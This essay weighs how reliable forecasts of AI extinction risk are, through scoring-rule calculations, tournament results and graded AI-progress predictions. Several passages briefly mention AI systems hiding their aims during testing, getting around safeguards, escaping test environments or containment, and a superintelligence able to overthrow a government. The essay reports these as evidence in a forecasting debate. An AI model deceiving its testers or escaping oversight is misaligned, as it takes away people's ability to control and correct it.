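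Even a lot of data may not help much in estimating the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular mathematical curve. Extending the curve to a death toll of the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next fifty years. But the attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of a thousand, and extending the curve to extinction covers a further factor of ten million. If the curve bends down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

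Deduction requires a reliable model. Narayanan and Kapoor think we have one for only one threat to humanity, asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often larger ones should occur. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a machine as capable as a human needs about as much computation as a brain. This assumption is much shakier, and it helps estimate only when such a machine might arrive, not whether people could control it.

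A reader of AI as Normal Technology pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to kill everyone if nobody tries to stop it, but AI poses no risk unless someone builds it, and the companies building it also try to make it controllable because customers want that. It is therefore unclear what safety work a "10% risk" estimate is based on. The reader concluded that such probabilities are useless, but it seems enough for forecasters to state which policies they assume.

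The remaining basis for these estimates is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even participants in a months-long tournament on these questions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. A good record in other areas doesn't solve the problem, since we wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

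How a question is asked can also greatly change the answer. titotal describes a survey in which members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. When researchers instead showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. This result is a good reason to ignore polls of people who haven't spent years on the subject, though those who have may give steadier estimates.

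All these objections apply to low estimates as much as to high ones.

### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why the estimates may be systematically too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier to believe it could end the world. In the AI safety community, they say, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. Many forecasters also spend time with people who worry about extinction, and averaging a group's estimates doesn't remove a bias that the whole group shares.

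These are reasonable suspicions, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. Narayanan and Kapoor also base an argument on how forecasters are scored. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They infer that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end, and add in a footnote that the rules reward reporting the mean of the range, even though the median might be closer to the person's "true belief".

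Reporting the mean of several possible risk levels doesn't exaggerate the risk. Suppose someone thinks the risk of disaster is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. If she faced many such situations, with each level of risk turning up equally often, disaster would occur in about 3.4% of them. Her probability of disaster is therefore about 3.4%, even though two of the three levels are far below that.

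Some biases push estimates up and others push them down. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, to avoid sounding overconfident, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within fifty years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. In the other direction, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015. Silver had split the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. That was probably too low for the later stages, since a candidate who gets through the early ones is likely to be strong. People who multiply the probabilities of each step to an AI catastrophe can make the same mistake.

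Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they had to trust anyone's numbers, they would trust superforecasters over AI experts. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk were much lower. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated the previous eighteen months of AI progress by more than AI experts did. This weakens the case for preferring the lower estimates, although forecasting progress isn't the same as forecasting extinction.

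### Can anyone detect the exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if forecasters exaggerated rare risks, we couldn't tell from their records on other rare events. They consider two standard rules for scoring a forecast once the outcome is known.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't, and a perfect score is zero. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Under both rules, people get the best score on average by stating what they believe.

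Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same, but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but we would need around 10⁸ forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their logarithmic scores, or 10¹² to see it in their Brier scores. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

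These figures depend on the explicit assumption that F and G forecast different events. Most of the difficulty comes from luck in which questions each forecaster gets. Forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, which removes that luck.

The essay doesn't include the calculation for shared questions, but it is fairly short. Let d be F's average advantage per question and v the variance of the difference between their scores on a question. For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the expected lead has to be 1.645 standard errors, so the number of questions needed is

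N = 1.645² × v ÷ d².

Write ε for G's floor of 0.01 and p for an event's true probability. F and G differ only when p is below ε. In those cases F's expected advantage under the Brier score is (ε − p)², which averages ε³/3 over all questions, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. Under the logarithmic score it is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

which averages about ε²/4, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵.

If the two forecasters forecast different events, v is twice the variance of one forecaster's score. That makes v 0.5 for the logarithmic score and about 0.078 for the Brier score. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical on 99 questions out of 100, and v falls to about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. If every question has a true probability below 1%, every question helps to tell the forecasters apart, so only a hundredth as many questions are needed.

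| Questions | Needed with logarithmic score | Needed with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, any probability | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events, any probability | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

For different events, the logarithmic figure is about twenty times theirs, because they gave only orders of magnitude, without the constants. For shared events, the number needed falls by a factor of about 20,000 with the logarithmic score and by a factor of more than twenty million with the Brier score.

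We can check the last row without a scoring rule. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 1,100 events, G's forecasts imply that eleven will happen. The true probabilities average 0.5%, so we should expect only five or six. If G's forecasts were right, the chance of five or fewer would be about 4%. The formula assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly when so few events happen. Correcting for this raises the figures in the last two rows by roughly 30%, so the answer is still about a thousand rare questions or a hundred thousand ordinary ones.

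That is a lot of questions, and rare events such as bank failures often come in clusters, which would raise the number needed. But a forecasting organisation could collect a thousand. Bigger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% chance to events whose real chance is one in a million, about 300 questions are enough to expose the error, because if the chances really were 1%, at least one of the events would happen 95% of the time.

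Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds for extremely small probabilities. If every question falls below the floor, detecting the floor with the logarithmic score takes about 11 divided by the floor questions, or about eleven million for a floor of one in a million. But anyone who claims that extinction really is that unlikely faces the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor say that scoring is extremely sensitive to underestimates. That is true once the event happens, but someone who says one in a million when the truth is one in ten thousand would typically have to make thousands of such forecasts before one of the events happened.

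The calculation also doesn't address their point about aliens and elections. A thousand well-judged forecasts about earthquakes and bank failures would show that someone doesn't exaggerate rare risks in general, but not that they understand superintelligence. And if a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be alive to score it.

### Whether the uncertainty cuts both ways

Near the end of the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on AI as Normal Technology, asking how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it.

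We can know that something changes a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A seat belt makes a driver safer whether or not we know how likely that driver is to crash. So the claim that restrictions raise the total risk doesn't contradict the rest of their argument, but it needs its own evidence, which in 2024 they only promised to supply later. When they did, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the claim became less clear. *AI as Normal Technology* says that restrictions "might help to contain a superintelligence" while making other risks worse, and that even the direction of the various policies' effects is uncertain. Whether restrictions raise the total risk then depends on how likely an uncontrollable superintelligence is, which they say nobody can estimate.

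Englander also noticed a gap in their advice. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. He agreed, but thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

The charge of selectivity applies best to a footnote. After listing reasons why risk estimates may be too high, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge there that estimates may also be too low for other reasons. They find those reasons less persuasive, but they leave them out mainly because they think people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. They add that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if someone used them to demand restrictions.

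A burden of proof determines who has to make a case before the government acts, not what is true. A defence lawyer can look only for weaknesses in the prosecution's evidence, and the jury may rightly acquit, but the acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, a list of upward biases can show that high estimates haven't justified a restriction, but concluding that the risk is low requires weighing the downward biases too.

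Narayanan and Kapoor do sometimes write as if they knew roughly how low the risk was. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist for putting it at only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that a techno-optimist would put the risk at no more than about 0.015%. They don't say that this is their own estimate.

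Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too, in vaguer words. She wants to know how much they think restrictions would increase the risk, and what range they mean when they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". She also thinks numbers are useful because people can watch them change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they gave 70%, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example shows the value of forecasting in geopolitics, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute, but it is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are useful.

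Another of her examples unintentionally shows why numbers are useful. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the current risk, which is ten times the starting estimate. Nobody could have caught the mistake if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" instead of giving numbers.

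Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer to both critics is about political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly would burden particular people now, and they are entitled to a better reason than "some forecasters said 5%", one they could accept. Someone could believe this while having no idea how large the risk is, so the argument doesn't rely on selective skepticism.

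But this argument supports less than AI as Normal Technology concludes from it. It gives a reason to refuse restrictions that rest on risk estimates alone, but it doesn't show that restrictions are likely to increase the risk. It also doesn't apply to restrictions backed by other reasons, such as tests in which a model got around its safeguards. People who would die in a catastrophe also have a claim on the state, and they could reasonably reject the belief that the danger is negligible. Another reader of the paper asked whether policymakers should ignore national security experts if many of them thought there was about a 5% chance of Russia using nuclear weapons in the next year. That estimate would be just as subjective, but few people would want a government to disregard it.

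### The forecasts in "AI as Normal Technology"

The 2025 essay describes much more fully what Narayanan and Kapoor expect instead. They say the idea that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, is a description, a prescription and "a prediction about the foreseeable future". They give no probabilities but say they are describing the median outcome.

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe could agree with an opponent of drastic measures about the median outcome, because the median depends only on the middle of the range. Even if that median forecast is right, most people who worry about AI might still be right to worry. The case against drastic measures has to come from the opponent's views about the bad end of the range.

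Narayanan and Kapoor's best-supported forecast is that AI will transform the economy over decades rather than years. Factories took nearly forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at around fifty uses of software to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or illness, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

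This meets their 2024 standard fairly well, since there are several earlier technologies to compare with and anyone can measure how fast people adopt AI. But the evidence is disputed. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario that includes Alexander, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI resembles past technologies.

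Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think luck limits what anyone can achieve at either, and that people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project team reply that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, which superforecasters later beat. The prediction is usefully specific, but the evidence for it is thin. It has also become harder to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that progress in AI can also improve the human side of the comparison.

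The forecasts that matter most for catastrophe are about whether people will keep control of advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that they will, partly because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be profitable. They say an AI that takes orders too literally, such as a robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They regard deception during testing, where an AI hides its real aims, as an engineering problem that developers can solve, with other AI systems helping to detect it.

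These are sensible arguments, but they don't meet the 2024 standard. Nobody has a theory that predicts whether developers could detect deception by a system much more capable than themselves, and there are no past cases. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the Industrial Revolution as a guide to losing control of AI. In 2025, they assumed that AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns to hold, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. They used this assumption mainly to predict how fast AI will spread, which is reasonable, but applying it to control is another way of choosing a reference class.

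Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals a "speculative risk", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where they think more observation wouldn't help much. The AI Futures Project team answers that the distinction doesn't hold, because new facts could change our estimate of the risk of nuclear war too. The team also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of treating deep uncertainty as certainty of safety.

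That accusation is partly unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on AI risks and early warning systems. They also say that policies should remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong, which largely answers Englander's second objection. But they don't always follow this rule. They recommend cautiously promoting open releases of AI models while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They add that governments should be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

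### How their position has changed

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their essay in AI as Normal Technology. They expected the world in 2027 to look much like the world in 2025, but said that the social effects of AI in three to five years were "anyone's guess". As with Cowen's forecasts about how fast AI will spread, these statements don't really contradict each other. They also described their thesis as a very weak claim, almost a tautology: AI does good or harm only when people use it, so people have many chances to shape the results.

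A claim that weak can't support much of a policy. In the same guide, they make a far stronger claim, that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their opposition to drastic measures depends on this forecast, and a pessimist could fairly ask what theory or past cases support it.

They have since made some concessions. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Thompson took up their question of whether AI is normal. He agreed with them about jobs but thought that the dangers of AI in cyberattacks and biology could justify extraordinary government action. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who can do harm without first reorganising a company. They wrote that they don't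 expect the transition to be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

They now accept that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted, though these need a stronger justification than other policies. They also regard limits on chip exports as a modest measure. But they still prefer to strengthen society's defences, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones and restrictions can't delay other developers for long. They cite the American government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption, which it later abandoned. For persuading someone who is worried, this argument about delay is better than the one about legitimacy, since it doesn't require the risk to be low. It still depends on forecasts of how quickly other developers will catch up, but people can measure the gap between models.

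The most important change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if this happened, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. They admitted only in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, and said people should take that possibility seriously.

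This position is more careful, but it brings back the kind of estimate that the 2024 essay rejected. If the framework might fail once AI starts to improve itself, anyone who relies on it has to estimate how likely that is and how soon. Someone who gives self-improvement a 30% chance within ten years, and thinks the framework has a 50% chance of surviving it, can be at most 85% confident in the framework over that period. A government that plans on AI being normal implicitly relies on a similar estimate.

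## What forecasting records show

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a months-long forecasting tournament from 2022 as evidence that estimates of extinction risk are mostly guesswork. We can now check some of the participants' shorter-range forecasts, and later projects have also collected and graded forecasts of AI progress. These records mostly concern test scores, prices and company revenues, and they provide much less direct evidence about catastrophe.

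### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or threats to humanity in general. They first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded persuasive written arguments and, on long-run questions, correct guesses about other participants' answers.

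Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament defined "catastrophe" as an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Neither definition covers a permanent loss of control that most people survive. The table combines the extinction estimates for AI with the overall medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

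| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI, and months of discussion changed few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when outcomes are unlikely to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is some evidence of bias, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it overtakes people would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

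Neither group was a neutral sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The superforecasters had earned their reputations mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within two years. One of them, Peter McCluskey, recalled that the organisers had spread the discussion across 59 questions and that many of the other superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was just hype.

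The tournament is good evidence that careful people with strong records can consider the risk low. Alexander gave it some weight and lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from 33% to 20–25%, although he had a low opinion of the skeptical arguments he had seen. He pointed out that survival until 2100 would be only slight evidence for one group over the other. If humanity survives, someone who trusts the two groups equally today should have 50.7% credence in the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and 49.3% in the experts' estimate of 3%.

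### The first thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI's performance in well-known tests. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the other three were how well it would score in competition maths (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

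| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the columns. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one test than to four. A single result favours the experts by a factor of only about two to four.

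Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI results alone therefore don't show that experts are better at forecasting technology.

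Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

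The success of trend extrapolation is a good reason to take trends in AI test scores seriously, but it helps much less with predicting extinction. There is no series of past AI catastrophes to extend, and the no-change algorithm would predict survival every year and be correct until the year extinction occurred.

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. Neither optimists nor pessimists can therefore claim that the better forecasters in this tournament were more likely to agree with them. But the test could easily have missed a modest relationship, because only four of the questions were about AI test scores and the participants' accuracy didn't differ much.

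More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will agree by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will agree, and the experts gave 9%.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

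AI progress has been difficult to forecast for years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 on forecasts of AI test scores. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. AI researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low. The crowd on Metaculus was among the best calibrated, so amateurs can sometimes forecast AI reasonably well.

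In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a three-year survey of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It published its first report that November and soon had to correct it (see the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*). The institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but it had presented their answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The two can differ greatly. Someone who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress while giving it a probability of zero.

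The panel has since come to expect faster change. In April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

Respondents to the same survey forecast the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The evaluation organisation METR tracks this record, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

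The *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is one of the few prominent forecasts to have mostly overestimated the pace of AI progress. It describes companies automating AI research and building superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. The best score on a standard programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the 85% predicted, but OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast.

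The scenario's authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they average the grades. Averaging over categories gave roughly 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. Even 65% is impressive for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction. But the grades cover only the years before the scenario's AI systems become able to take over, so they don't test the part about catastrophe.

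By autumn 2026, even people who expected rapid progress were revising their forecasts. In September an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would do it that year. It adds that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but have also underestimated AI progress.

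The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised his AI forecast in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In about two years, AI had gone from struggling with high-school competition maths to solving a Millennium problem. Patel thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research because much of that work also consists of well-defined problems whose solutions a computer can check. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI research depends on that ability less than mathematics does.

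The *AI 2027* team had also moved its dates later and then brought them forward again. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, made less than three months earlier, had given an effect that large less than a 4% chance. They now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would rather use than its human researchers. METR's estimate is quite uncertain (anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate seems plausible), so the new forecast may also need revising.

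Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects slower progress. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively within three years without much more computing power. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is slow by the standards of late 2026, but it is ten years earlier than the expert panel's median date for AGI (the definitions differ).

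### Failed warnings and failed dismissals

In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay from the late 1990s, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people would almost certainly misuse it and hoped superintelligence would come first. No such machines exist yet. Skeptics reasonably cite this as a failed warning from someone who is now nearly certain about AI. But he was about twenty when he wrote it, and he later disowned what he had written before 2002.

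A fair account of Yudkowsky's record would include his other forecasts as well as his nanotechnology guess. In a public exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, he gave at least a 16% chance to AI winning Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, and the superforecasters in the tournament gave it 2.3%. All of them thought it unlikely, but it happened, and Yudkowsky's forecast was the closest. Citing only the nanotechnology guess or only the Olympiad forecast can make his record look much worse or better than it is.

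AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions. Four came true late or not at all. Hinton thought AI would soon replace radiologists, Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were also too early. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than most. Todd looked at a wider set of forecasts and concluded that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. He found that what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

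Just as many dismissals have failed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the recent breakthroughs in maths, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and other computer scientists said they would start to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. Both have now happened. He complains that many skeptics name a new achievement to wait for and then insist that nobody ever doubted the last one.

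The skeptics who do this are ignoring a test that they set themselves. But when a skeptic wrongly dismisses AI's abilities, that is only indirect evidence about catastrophe. Marcus was wrong about mathematics, which is a good reason to discount his views on what AI will be able to do next. His prediction that AI won't kill everyone by 2030 also depends on whether AI systems would try to, and whether people could stop them. Similarly, the late arrival of nanotechnology is weak evidence about whether an AI's goals will match its makers' intentions.

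### How much a safe step should change an estimate

Some warnings look like failures when they aren't. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 and then 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine each time. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

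The doctor only said that each dose might be dangerous, and one safe dose doesn't refute that. Alexander compares the doctor to people who worried that AI models above a certain size might be unsafe, then worried about larger models when the first ones turned out to be fine. In an earlier case, OpenAI partly withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then released the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of it. That was reassuring about GPT-2 but showed very little about models thousands of times larger.

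A safe step should still lower the estimate, by an amount that depends on how strong the warning was. Suppose you have a credence c in a theory that gives each step a probability h of causing harm, and the only rival theory says that every step is safe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives your new credence in the warning after one safe step as

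c(1 − h) ÷ [c(1 − h) + (1 − c)].

The table starts from even odds between the two theories.

| Harm predicted at each step | Credence after one safe step | After three safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| 20% | 44.4% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The first row is Alexander's own example, which he applied to the risk that sending new weapons to Ukraine would lead Russia to use a nuclear weapon. Three safe steps hardly lower the credence in a warning of 2% per step, and it would take about 109 to bring that credence down to 10%. If the warning was 90% each time, three safe steps almost completely refute it.

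In the table, every step is equally risky, but a higher dose is usually more dangerous than a lower one. For example, a drug might be given in ten increasing doses, with a 50% chance that one of them is the first lethal dose and each equally likely to be it. The first dose then has a 5% chance of killing the patient. After five safe doses, the chance that any remaining dose is lethal has fallen from 50% to 33%, but the chance that the next dose is lethal has risen from 5% to 6.7%. The patient can therefore be right to worry less about the drug overall while the doctor is right to worry more about the next dose.

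Several harmless generations of AI models should make people somewhat less worried about AI in general, but the next generation could easily still be the riskiest so far.

But a warning isn't a forecast if no safe step could weaken it. If a disaster at some step would have supported the warning, getting through that step safely must count against it, at least slightly. Alexander imagines a woman, Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will become dictators if they win. Unlike the danger from a drug, this danger has no particular reason to grow with each election, so repeated false alarms should lower our trust in her.

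A pessimist may say that good behaviour by today's models proves nothing, because a dangerous AI would behave well too. This is consistent only if the pessimist doesn't also treat every instance of bad behaviour as strong confirmation of danger. If bad behaviour is much more likely when AI is dangerous, then good behaviour is evidence of safety. Optimists are inconsistent in the same way when they count each well-behaved model as reassurance but dismiss every escape from a test environment as a software bug.

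A forecast is much easier to test when it gives a date and a probability. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to his forecast and a rival's forecast of 5%. If the year passes without a slowdown or such a system, the reader's credence in Christiano's forecast should fall from 50% to about 41%. If companies slow down, the forecast remains untested.

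### From capabilities to catastrophe

Forecasts about AI can concern how fast its capabilities grow, what society does with them, and whether catastrophe follows. Most of the forecasts that have been scored against outcomes concern capabilities. Nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress, and superforecasters usually underestimated it more than AI experts did. Extending recent trends would have been fairly accurate.

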